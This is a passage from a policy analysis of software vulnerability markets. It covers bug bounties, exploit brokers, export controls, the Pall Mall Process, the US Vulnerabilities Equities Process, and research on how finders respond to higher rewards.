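The team concluded that adding more finders, through bounties or otherwise, helps most with immature software. Better discovery tools and techniques reduce the stockpile more efficiently, and matter most once the software has matured. Moussouris explained the second result in Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. Not all experts will work for defenders, and training new ones is slow, but a tool lets less skilled people find more flaws. Houghton and Siegel added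 that when a product has very few flaws, the best policy is to remove them before anyone can discover them.

A tool can drain the stockpile only if it finds the flaws that attackers find, and Houghton and Siegel suggested that defenders learn the tools attackers use. But Moussouris told Threatpost in 2015, long before AI became a discovery tool, that the best offensive finders do not use tools, because they are good enough to manage without them. Lemos (2015) reports in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* that she accepted that bounties and tools together would leave well-funded state programmes unaffected. The model therefore supports tools more as a defence against ordinary criminals than as a way to disarm an intelligence agency. HackerOne's account also leaves out what a tool costs and how much it improves a defender's search, which a claim about efficiency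 needs.

### Paying for tools and paying early

Along with the model, HackerOne announced that the Internet Bug Bounty would start paying for tools that find flaws or help people judge which ones are exploitable. The non-profit programme, sponsored by Facebook and Microsoft, already paid for flaws in widely shared software such as OpenSSL. The tools had to be publicly available, with a write-up that preferably pointed to flaws they had already found. Criminals can use a published tool too, but a software maker can run it on new code before release, when outsiders usually can't search that code. According to Aikido's *Bug bounty isn't dead*, the programme has since stopped paying bounties, after flaws were found faster than they could be fixed.

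Moussouris had proposed that Microsoft buy tools before she had permission to buy flaws. When one person reported a batch of vulnerabilities, she suspected that a new tool had found them, and she wanted to license it so that Microsoft could improve its own testing.

Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013) announced bounties that applied similar reasoning to methods of attack. The company offered up to $100,000 for a new way around the Windows protections that make individual flaws hard to exploit reliably, and up to $50,000 more for an idea that would block it. A report of a new technique can help Microsoft stop a whole class of attacks, while an ordinary bounty report leads to one repair.

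Microsoft timed its third bounty of 2013 for a period when it had almost no competition from other buyers. Moussouris dismissed trying to be the highest bidder as "a checkers move". She explained in Microsoft's *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013) that three years earlier, people who wanted their flaws fixed had mostly reported them directly to Microsoft, even though some legal buyers were already paying. Since then, more of them had begun to hold flaws back until a product's final release, because buyers such as the Zero Day Initiative often did not pay for flaws in test versions. Microsoft therefore offered up to $11,000 for a critical flaw in the preview of Internet Explorer 11, but only during the first thirty days.

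Microsoft paid six people a total of $28,000 for fifteen flaws, or under $1,900 per flaw (The Hacker News, 2013). Microsoft's *Bounty News Update Bountiful Harvest* (2013) reports that the company had received no reports serious enough for a security bulletin in the same period of the previous browser's test phase. The rise from none to fifteen is striking, though a comparison of two browser versions cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity or the new code.

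The bounty probably did more to speed up reports than to keep flaws from attackers. The first winner worked for Google, and Microsoft's *New Bounty Programs One Week In* (2013) mentions entrants who had previously reported flaws only through legal brokers and only after the test phase ended. Microsoft said that it wanted to attract these people and that it was not competing with the black market. Early reports are still valuable because the maker can fix a flaw before most customers install the product, and an attacker who finds it later has nothing to stockpile. Apple takes the same approach today, paying bonuses for flaws in test versions of its software.

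### Insiders who plant or steal flaws

Moussouris also told the Senate hearing that very high rewards might tempt a developer to conspire with an outsider. The developer would write a flaw into the product, the outsider would report it, and the two would share the bounty. She named no case of this happening. Makers keep records of who changed which line of code, which should deter some people, but a planted flaw can look like an honest mistake.

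Stealing flaws is simpler than planting them. In July 2022, HackerOne disclosed that one of its employees had read reports submitted to its customers, then reported the same flaws to those customers under another identity to claim further bounties. The employee had access for less than three months and collected several payments before a customer became suspicious. The fraud did not depend on million-dollar rewards, so capping top rewards would not have prevented it.

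The offensive market also tempts insiders, and limiting bounties does nothing to stop them from stealing exploits to sell. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components from the company and selling them to a Russian broker.

Moussouris was at the Senate to discuss a different abuse by outsiders. In 2016, intruders had downloaded the records of 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, and Uber had paid them $100,000 and treated the payment as a bug bounty. She asked why a hacker would follow the rules for $10,000 if stealing data paid ten times as much. She said makers should set their rewards in advance and never negotiate them.

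### Whether large rewards drew developers away

Apple has come closest to testing a ceiling on rewards. In 2019 it raised its top reward from $200,000 to $1 million, or $1.5 million in some circumstances. In Dark Reading's *Apple's New Bounty Program Has Huge Incentives, Big Risks*, Moussouris predicted that offensive buyers would raise their prices, that insiders might collude with outsiders, and that Apple might find it harder to recruit and keep staff. Apple (2025) still announced a further increase, to $2 million from that November and over $5 million with bonuses.

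No exodus from Apple or Google has come to light, and the sums that finders actually receive suggest why:

| Company | Period | Total paid | People paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2020 to October 2025 | over $35 million | over 800 | about $44,000 |
| Google | 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | about $23,000 |
| Microsoft | record year reported in 2026 | $20 million | 562 | about $36,000 |

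The Google figures come from heise online's *Google* and the Microsoft figures from Abdullahi's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (2026). Apple's average covers more than five years. None of these averages would replace an American security engineer's salary. A few people earn far more, and Apple has paid $500,000 for several individual reports, but such cases are rare. In the 2019 talk *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder*, Moussouris noted that only about a hundred of the more than 300,000 people registered on one platform had earned $100,000 or more. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) compared living off bounties to quitting a job to play poker.

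Moussouris herself now describes a labour market in which an exodus seems unlikely. She told Computer Weekly, in *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, that most bounty hunters struggle to make a living, and that the few who can find the best flaws would mostly rather have a contract or a full-time job. Ellis, her collaborator on the 2015 model, later warned with Stevens in *Bounty Everything* that badly designed programmes rely on a worldwide pool of workers in insecure jobs.

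This evidence has limits. CyberScoop reports that in one set of HackerOne data, 5% of the hunters found 23% of the flaws. Where skill is that concentrated, a company could suffer from losing a few of its best people, and outsiders would not notice. Apple's largest rewards also go to complete exploit chains, which are scarce enough to fall under Moussouris's own exception for rare discoveries.

Ordinary flaws earn far less. Google quadrupled its base reward for a memory-corruption flaw in Chrome to $2,000 in October 2026, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. Frei and Rochford's programme would have paid $150,000 for any high-severity flaw, well above the $60,000 at which the developer in the invented example would think of quitting. Apple's experience therefore counts against the fear that one enormous prize will make a company's developers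 quit, but it is little guide to the effect of six-figure prices for common flaws, which Moussouris originally warned about.

Her warning about a shortage of people to do the repairs has held up better. She complained in her written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Katie Moussouris* (Moussouris, 2018), that bounties were producing more bug hunters but not necessarily more bug fixers. In her 2019 talk, she said that Microsoft's security address received 150,000 to 200,000 genuine messages a year, and that the staff who sorted them had the highest turnover in the company's security response centre. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Apple limited how many reports a finder could have open, after unchecked AI findings swamped its reviewers. A maker in that position runs out of reviewers long before it reaches any price ceiling,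 and would do better to hire people to check reports and fix flaws than to raise its rewards.

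## The argument for restricting the exploit trade

People who favour restricting the exploit trade focus on the buyers, because larger rewards and better tools do little to stop a government that will pay whatever an exploit costs. A finder who sells to a broker often breaks no law, outsiders rarely hear of the sale, and the customer may be a state that wants the flaw left open. Bounties don't change these conditions, but governments can, because they are the brokers' main customers and because brokers need contracts, bank accounts and sometimes export licences.

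British intelligence believes that about a hundred states have acquired commercial hacking tools, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*. CyberScoop reported that spyware vendors were behind 64% of the mobile and browser zero-days that attackers were known to have exploited in 2023. The true share may be lower, since researchers hunt for spyware and an intelligence agency's own exploits are harder to catch. Even so, if regulators could control the commercial trade, they would address much of the problem for phones and browsers.

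### What the middlemen do

Little of this trade leaves a public record, so in autumn 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held round tables and interviews with people who work in it. They included senior staff of American and European hacking companies, security researchers, and brokers who supply European and allied governments. The think tank also reviewed academic work, policy documents and press reports. The interviewees are anonymous and mostly from the Western side of the market, so the study is a better guide to brokers who sell to Western governments than to those who sell to governments such as Russia's.

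A broker typically sells a single exploit, sometimes to another broker. A reseller sells a finished product such as spyware, often under a new name, and adds training, technical support or rented servers. Both can get products to customers the original seller could not openly supply. In 2018 Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In Mexico, resellers of the Pegasus spyware wrote contracts vague enough to hide the product and its maker.

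Brokers also save spyware companies time, because they know who is looking for which part of an exploit chain and who might have it. Interviewees said that each broker adds 10–15% to the price. That markup does not easily explain the former White House official's account of a $100,000 flaw reaching its customer at $750,000 or more, since even at 15% per resale it would take fifteen resales to reach that price. Presumably an early reseller takes a much bigger cut when the finder does not know the market.

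Most buyers want exploits for iPhones and Android phones. According to the interviewees, this encourages some middlemen to sell the same exploit to several spyware companies, all of which lose it once the maker fixes the flaw.

### Ways to restrict the trade

Sanctions let a government freeze the assets of a named person or company and forbid its citizens and firms to deal with them. The US imposed sanctions on the Russian broker Operation Zero in 2026. A government can do this without help from the target's home country, but it must first identify the target, which can then keep doing business with customers and banks that the sanctions don't reach.

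Export controls require a seller to get a licence before exporting a listed product or the technical knowledge behind it. Officials can refuse the licence if the customer is likely to misuse what is sold. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence under which Hacking Team exported its spyware, so the company needed permission for each sale outside the European Union. It survived and now operates as Memento Labs.

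Sellers can also route sales around export controls. The Israeli spyware company QuaDream had a reseller, InReach, that existed only to promote its products outside Israel and helped it avoid export rules. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) recommended that governments publish export licences and make it harder for vendors to shop around for lenient jurisdictions. Controls on software also miss much of what the customer is buying. Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) argued that export controls had focused attention on malware, and that policy should consider the whole hacking operation.

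A government could instead make middlemen disclose whom they deal with. The 2026 study recommends "Know Your Vendor" rules, which would require any broker or reseller bidding for government hacking contracts to name its suppliers, subcontractors, investors and parent companies. Officials could then check for ties to sanctioned firms before signing. The study also recommends fuller company registers that list owners and former names, to make it harder for a disgraced firm to reappear under a new name. Finally, it proposes a voluntary certificate for brokers with a good record, who would get quicker licences for low-risk sales and a better chance of government work.

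These rules would affect brokers who want Western government contracts, and the certificate gives them a reason to comply. The rules would have little effect on a broker that sells only to Russian agencies. A disclosure rule also depends on honest answers, which officials would struggle to check when a supplier is one person using a false name.

Governments can act fastest on their own purchases. In 2023 President Biden barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. The order covered complete spyware products, so agencies could still buy individual exploits.

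### The Pall Mall Process

A government that tightens its rules alone may send business elsewhere. Britain and France therefore launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to agree on common rules for what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware, hacking services and the exploits behind them.

The Pall Mall Process (2025) published a code of practice for states that April, which draws on most of the instruments above. Under the code, export licences should name a specific user and a lawful purpose, and officials should weigh the risk of repression before granting them. Governments should assess their suppliers, consider excluding those that behave irresponsibly, and find ways to penalise people who profit from misuse, such as prosecution or financial and travel restrictions. They should also discourage former government hackers from using their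 skills irresponsibly.

The code is voluntary, and many of its commitments are only to explore opportunities. Twenty-five states endorsed it at first, according to Lawfare, and 27 had by November 2026.

That month the process added guidelines for companies (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Under these, firms should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Firms face no penalties for ignoring the guidelines, and any pressure has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Of the 43 countries at the conference, 14 endorsed the guidelines, including the US, Germany, Italy and Japan.

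Civil society groups had asked for more. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted mandatory "kill switches" that could disable a misused product. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told him that there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to implement either document. Without such tracking, it is hard to tell whether the code has prevented any sales. Some participants had also complained in 2025 that Britain and France were trying to limit other states' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

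### How the US decides which flaws to keep

The same governments that want flaws fixed in their hospitals and power grids also want to read an adversary's messages through flaws in the same software. Restricting brokers does not settle this conflict, because agencies employ finders of their own. The Pall Mall code asks states to define a process for deciding what to do with the flaws they discover. The US has had one since 2010, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" here means the interests that each agency has at stake.)

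An agency that finds a zero-day describes it to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one working day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to respond, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The review board includes the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which use flaws, and the Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend against them. The departments of State and Commerce also take part. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.

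When the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven working days to pass it on. Otherwise the board looks at the flaw again each year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it. It can also choose something in between, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

A charter published in 2017 sets out the criteria. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and considers whether another method would work as well. It also takes into account the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable,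 overriding interest" in using the flaw.

Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt from the multi-agency review, although the agency must report them to the board's chair. A seller who wants to supply several customers has good reason to demand such an agreement, so the review may miss exploits that other buyers also hold.

Few figures on the outcomes are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new and ten had been reviewed and kept secret by the board in earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not track how many the makers then fixed. The appendix does not include the number of flaws the board decided to keep secret.

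Officials had earlier said that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that held for the new submissions in 2023, the board kept at most three of about 32 secret. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released. That is possible, especially if the board used to review more flaws, but it is some reason to doubt that the board keeps so few each year.

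Agencies also did not always follow the rules. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and it did so internally. Congress has since required annual reports, but the rest of the process is policy that a president can change.

### Disclosing flaws or keeping them

An agency that tried to serve the whole public would disclose a flaw when

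*q* × *H* > *V*

Here *q* is the chance that an attacker will find and use the flaw before it disappears for other reasons, *H* is the harm that a fix would prevent, and *V* is the value of the access the agency would lose. If a flaw gives access worth $5 million and could cause $200 million of damage if an attacker used it (both figures are invented), disclosure is the better choice when *q* is above 2.5%.

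The case for disclosing more is that *H* can be very large, and the people who would suffer it have no vote on the board. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to disrupt British hospitals, among many other victims. A secret exploit can therefore reach criminals through a leak even if nobody else discovers the flaw.

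AI strengthens this case by raising *q*. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explained that Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, now sees a greater risk that several parties will find the same flaw. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the US must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will discover so many more.

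The case for keeping some flaws secret is that *V* can also be large. Police with a warrant may have no other way into a suspect's phone, and a targeted hack is less intrusive than weakening everyone's encryption. An agency that discloses a flaw also gives up its own access, while rivals that rely on different flaws keep theirs. The case is strongest for a flaw in something few people use, such as equipment in a foreign military network, because a fix would protect hardly anyone at home.

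Nobody can measure these quantities well. Moussouris told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from its own flaws, because other companies build its code into medical devices and cash machines without its knowledge. The government could help by publishing why it released those ten older flaws. If the reason was that others had begun exploiting them, outsiders would learn something about how often other people find the flaws a government keeps secret.

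### What restrictions cost

Badly drafted controls can stop the flaw reports that defenders depend on. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The members were targeting surveillance exports such as Hacking Team's, but they also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software. Someone who finds a flaw and explains to the product's foreign maker how to exploit it may be exporting that technology.

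When the US proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, Google objected that it might need thousands of licences for its ordinary security work. HP, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The US dropped its draft, but the Wassenaar members took until December 2017, four years after the original rule, to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Moussouris helped negotiate this change, which dealt with the main complaint.

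AI has raised the problem again. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the US government used its export-control powers in June 2026 to pull an Anthropic model that was good at finding and exploiting flaws, three days after the company released it to vetted defenders. Officials cleared the model for a small group of defenders later that month. Restricting a tool that works for both attack and defence will delay some repairs, while attackers can continue to use other tools.

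Strict rules may also push sellers towards worse customers. A finder who won't identify themselves to a British broker can look for one who doesn't ask. Lawful buyers then lose suppliers, while the exploits remain on the market. The rules would hurt small firms most, since they can't spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many sales. The US government has its own reasons to keep such firms in business. Under a recent presidential memorandum, it is seeking to enlist private contractors for hacking operations against foreign criminals. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that large companies will accept the legal risks.

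### Combining restriction with payment

Restricting the exploit trade can let a smaller bounty compete with a broker's offer. In the earlier hypothetical example, the finder needed a bounty of more than $1.025 million to turn down a broker's offer of $2 million with an even chance of payment. If sanctions and purchasing rules drove away enough customers to cut that chance to one in four, a bounty of just over $400,000 would be enough. Threatening the finder directly has less effect at these prices, since an extra $50,000 in expected legal penalties would lower the necessary bounty by only $62,500. The broker could make up for the lower chance of payment by doubling its offer to $4 million, but only if it had a customer willing to pay that much.

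Restricting the trade is safer if sellers still have a legal buyer. Someone who has spent months on an exploit and can no longer sell it to a respectable broker may otherwise take it to a criminal. Frei and Rochford's buyer of last resort could buy the exploit where the product's maker has no bounty. The Pall Mall code also allows for payment, since under it states should make clear that legitimate security work includes bug bounties.

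The two policies conflict if a government buys flaws for defence and keeps some for attack. A separate public buyer, with a duty to report every flaw it bought to the maker, would avoid that problem. If the purchases instead went through the US review process, the government would at least have to end the exemption for non-disclosure agreements.

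## Whether higher rewards bring in more serious flaws

Paying more for flaws only helps defenders if finders respond to the money. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of supply, which here means the percentage change in flaws reported for each 1% change in the reward:

elasticity = (% change in flaws reported) / (% change in reward)

The elasticity matters to a maker because it also pays the higher reward to people who would have reported at the old rate. In an invented example, a programme receives 100 reports a year at $1,000 each and then doubles the reward. If the elasticity is 0.2, it gets 120 reports and its bill rises from $100,000 to $240,000, so each of the 20 extra reports costs $7,000. If the elasticity is 2, it gets 300 reports for $600,000, and each extra report costs $2,500.

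### Google's increase of July 2024

The best evidence comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main bounty programme, which mostly covers its websites and online services, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards rose most for flaws in Tier 0, Google's name for the systems where a break-in would have the widest effects. Researchers, most of them at Google, then compared the flaws reported in the eighteen months before the increase with those reported in the six months after.

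The researchers counted 957 flaws from 487 finders, leaving out duplicates and those from special grants or events. In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, so they counted flaws from both programmes together. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose rewards had not gone up.

Reports might have been rising before July anyway, so the team did more than compare averages. They fitted a straight line to the monthly totals on each side of the increase:

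*Y* = α + β₀*T* + β₁*D* + β₂*DT* + ε

*Y* is the number of flaws reported in a month, and *T* is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. *D* is 0 before the increase and 1 afterwards. The old trend has level α and slope β₀, and ε is random variation. β₁ measures any sudden jump in July, and β₂ measures any change in the slope. The change in slope matters because a difficult flaw can take months to find, so someone who started looking in July might have had nothing to report until the autumn. The team also used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data better than one.

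Total reports rose by about 13 a month, from roughly 37 to 50. The Chow test found a break in July, but neither the jump nor the change in slope was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the team removed cloud products, which had accounted for about 40% of the flaws before the split, the overall rise disappeared. The higher rewards may have increased the total, but these results are not firm evidence that they did.

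The rise in the most valuable reports is much clearer. Google received six reports of Tier 0 flaws in the eighteen months before it raised rewards and twenty in the six months after. Reports that its reviewers marked as having high merit, usually because they were exceptionally thorough or novel, rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. For Tier 0 flaws, both the jump and the change in slope were statistically significant at the 5% level. High-merit reports showed no clear jump but a steeper slope, as expected if such work takes months. Both increases remained when the team left out cloud products, and the comparison programmes showed no significant change.

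| Type of flaw | Reports a month before | Reports a month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The figure of 7.24 is too uncertain to plan a budget around because it is based on a starting point of six flaws, but even the bottom of its interval is ten times the elasticity for flaws in general. The average payment for a Tier 0 flaw rose from about $7,400 to $16,600, and Google's monthly bill for them rose from about $2,500 to $55,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in Tier 0 flaws reported, each extra flaw cost about $17,600. That is only slightly more than the new average payment, because Google had been receiving so few of these flaws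 that it spent little on paying the higher rate for ones it would have received anyway.

The new rewards seem to have drawn finders to Google's most sensitive systems, but there is weaker evidence that the flaws they found were more severe. A flaw's tier depends on which system it is in, while its severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. Reports of high or critical severity rose by an average of five to six a month, but the team found no clear jump, change in slope or break in July. The elasticity for these reports was also not much higher than for all flaws.

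The elasticities also depend on what Google actually paid, and average payments change with the mix of flaws that finders send in. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the advertised rewards had not gone up. The rise in valuable reports may not have lasted. Tier 0 and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, possibly because finders had already reported the flaws they could find.

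### Who responded to the money

Much of the rise in valuable reports came from veterans, people who had reported flaws to Google before July 2024. They reported fewer flaws in total, which is normal because some people always drop out. But they found more of the flaws for which Google had raised its rewards most, so some of them probably could have found such flaws earlier but hadn't thought it worth the effort.

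The increase in rewards coincided with the arrival of a small group who were unusually productive in their first six months, but it did not bring a rush of newcomers. The team checked that the group's high output was not due to one exceptional person.

The researchers suggest that the programme has two kinds of finder. Incidental finders come across flaws while using Google's products for something else. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but beyond that a bigger reward changes little. Professionals get much of their income from finding flaws and go where the pay is best. Most participants are incidental finders, which would explain why a large increase in rewards hardly affected the number of newcomers.

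The productive newcomers may have moved from another company's programme, but the data cannot show whether they did. If they did, part of Google's gain came from other programmes losing researchers. This matters for proposals such as Frei and Rochford's buyer of last resort, which would raise rewards for hundreds of makers at once. A single company can attract experts from its rivals by paying more, but this advantage disappears if the rivals raise their rewards too. A general increase could therefore have a much smaller effect than Google's did.

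The study has other limits. Most of its authors work for Google, whose programme they were assessing, and they could not tell whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws. It also covers 2023 and 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws were widely used, so a reward increase of the same size today might bring in very different reports.

### Why the HackerOne data show a weaker response

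In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) produced the first academic estimate of how finders respond to pay. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of companies' bounty programmes from HackerOne's records, covering August 2014 to January 2020. For a programme in the middle of the range, which received four valid reports a month, they estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. At that rate, a 10% higher bounty would bring the programme one extra report every one to two years.

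Sridhar and Ng's result is close to Google's figure of 0.21 for all flaws. They counted every valid report equally, regardless of severity. At Google, Tier 0 flaws made up only about 1% of reports before the increase, so a tenfold rise in them added just 8% to the total. Counting only the total would have missed most of what Google gained.

Sridhar and Ng had no reliable data on severity, so they think they probably underestimated the elasticity. In a month when finders report one critical flaw and nothing else, the average bounty is high and the number of reports is low, which makes it look as though high pay discourages reporting. They also tried to separate cause from effect for the number of new programmes and the time companies took to fix flaws, but not for the bounty itself. A company may raise its bounty because reports have fallen, which would hide some of the benefit of paying more.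 Sridhar and Ng allowed for the age of each programme, which should remove part of this problem.

The programme managers they interviewed at HackerOne thought that beginners cared least about the size of a bounty, because they wanted exposure, and that the best finders cared most, because they had other offers. This fits what happened at Google, and it means that an average over all finders is a poor guide to the people who find the most valuable flaws. Such people are rare. In *Platform Openness*, Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) examined the records of Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, from 2012 to mid-2021. Of the 31,754 people who had submitted a report, only 17.5% had earned any money, and the top 100 had earned 44% of all the rewards.

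Sridhar and Ng concluded from the low elasticity that finders mostly care about things other than money. This doesn't follow, because people who care only about money will also respond weakly to a higher reward if they have already found most of the flaws they can. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, mention Sridhar and Ng's interpretation, but their own model assumes that finders consider what they will earn. In the model, experts join a programme only if they expect to earn enough to justify the effort. When a platform demands more from each report, such as a working demonstration or a deposit, some experts leave. Those who stay search harder, but not enough to make up for the loss, so attackers succeed more often.

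Ng worked for HackerOne, which had a commercial interest in the finding that companies can benefit from bounties without paying much. The finding is plausible for a small company that wants more reports of ordinary flaws, but it is of little use to a maker that wants to attract the few people who can break into its most sensitive systems.

### The crowd that arrived in the pandemic

Finders also respond to what they could earn elsewhere. In spring 2020, many people lost their jobs or had to take leave because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and some turned to bug bounties. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, used Bugcrowd's data to compare March to May 2020 with the same months in other years.

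| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 | 30,955 |
| Valid reports | 9,525 | 25,864 | 10,195 |
| Different flaws reported | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |

Valid reports rose by 172% in a year, but the number of different flaws rose by only 23%, about the same rate as the year before. Most of the extra reports described flaws that someone else had already reported. Duplication was worst in public programmes, which anyone may join. Companies running them received about 12,000 more valid reports than in spring 2019 but learned of only 36 more flaws.

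The duplicates also reduced what finders could expect to earn. The chance that a valid report would earn a reward fell from 36% to 16%. These figures include programmes that award only points, which count towards a finder's ranking. In programmes that paid money, the average payment per valid report fell by 45%. Most of the newcomers left. People who joined in spring 2020 sent 89% fewer reports the following spring, while earlier groups cut back by between 43% and 62% in their second year.

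Zrahia and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity. They calculate that if companies had opened enough new programmes to keep the chance of a reward at its usual level, finders would have reported more than twice as many different flaws. The estimate assumes the newcomers would have done as well on new targets as on existing ones, which seems reasonable for easy flaws but less so for difficult ones. Either way, a maker gains little by attracting many beginners to a product others have already searched. Google's increase was more useful because it attracted a few skilled people to systems that finders had mostly neglected.

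### What finders say about their motives

Surveys are a more direct but less reliable way to learn what finders want. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) conducted the most careful one, reported in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. They asked 56 bounty hunters to list everything that influenced them, then had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. Money and the chance to learn came out as the most important benefits. When choosing between programmes, hunters paid most attention to scope (the systems and kinds of flaw covered) because it affects their chance of finding something.

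Reputation was one of the least important motives. This fits poorly with the idea that public credit can replace cash, as it partly does in Gal-Or and colleagues' model. If the hunters described themselves accurately, a maker that offers a place on a leaderboard instead of a larger bounty may be disappointed. But people may not like to admit that they care about status. Public credit can also lead to paid work, which a hunter might count as money.

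The hunters complained mainly that companies answered slowly or not at all and disputed how serious flaws were. An unanswered message or a downgraded flaw makes a bounty less attractive to a hunter deciding whether to report, just as a smaller reward would.

The platforms run much larger surveys, which Akgul and colleagues regard as marketing. In HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 85% of respondents said they hacked to learn and 76% to make money. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), based on more than 2,000 responses, found that 74% hacked for financial gain, 36% for the greater good and 29% for recognition. Yet 85% said that reporting a critical flaw was more important than making money from it. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and Bugcrowd has a commercial reason to publish the answer because it sells the services of ethical hackers.

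Respondents' accounts of what they had done are more informative. In the Bugcrowd survey, 65% said they had at some point kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no clear way to report it. In HackerOne's survey, 27% said they had failed to report a flaw because they had no channel for reporting it, and 19% because nobody offered a bounty. For a company that doesn't yet accept reports, publishing an address for them and promising not to sue the people who send them would probably bring in more flaws per dollar than a generous reward.

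### Whether the extra flaws would have reached attackers

This research covers only reports that defenders received or the motives of people who already send them. It doesn't show whether a finder would otherwise have sold a flaw to an attacker, which would take evidence about the sellers. The veterans who turned to Google's Tier 0 systems might have turned down a broker to do so, but otherwise they might equally have spent the autumn looking for less valuable flaws at Google. The researchers could not check what brokers were offering at the time. They also studied a programme centred on online services, whereas brokers' customers mostly want exploits for phones.

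Zrahia and colleagues suggest that more bounty programmes would draw trade away from the grey and black markets. Their data cover only submissions to Bugcrowd, so this is a guess about people outside the data. The newcomers of 2020 are also unlikely to have been diverted from those markets, since most were finding flaws that other people had already reported and that no broker would have wanted.

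Sridhar and Ng found one hint that some finders do consider other buyers. Financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, a large gap when the typical programme received four. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had suggested to them that finders are less likely to report flaws that criminals can easily turn into money, and a flaw in a bank's systems is an obvious example. But banks also spend heavily on security, so there may have been fewer flaws to find.

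## Whether would-be sellers take a legal offer

People who sell exploits seldom explain their choices in public, so direct evidence that bounties persuade them to report flaws instead is limited to a few known cases. There is more evidence from cryptocurrency, where anyone can see how much the finder of a flaw could have stolen instead of reporting it.

### What finders would do without a bounty

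Many finders would report a flaw to the software maker without a bounty, so paying them doesn't change where the flaw goes. Others would publish it. In the 1990s software makers often ignored people who told them about flaws, or reported those people to the authorities. Frustrated finders turned to Bugtraq, a public mailing list started in 1993, according to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022). Several flaws in Netscape's web browser appeared there. In 1995 Netscape launched the first scheme called a "bug bounty", with a budget of $50,000, and paid only for flaws that finders kept quiet about. It seems to have worried more about bad publicity than about criminals buying flaws.

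Some finders would tell nobody about a flaw. Those who keep quiet only because a company has no channel for reports are probably the easiest to persuade to report, since an address to write to may be enough. But a flaw that its finder forgets about does no harm until somebody else discovers it, so the benefit comes from depletion (leaving one fewer flaw for attackers to find) rather than from depriving attackers of a supplier.

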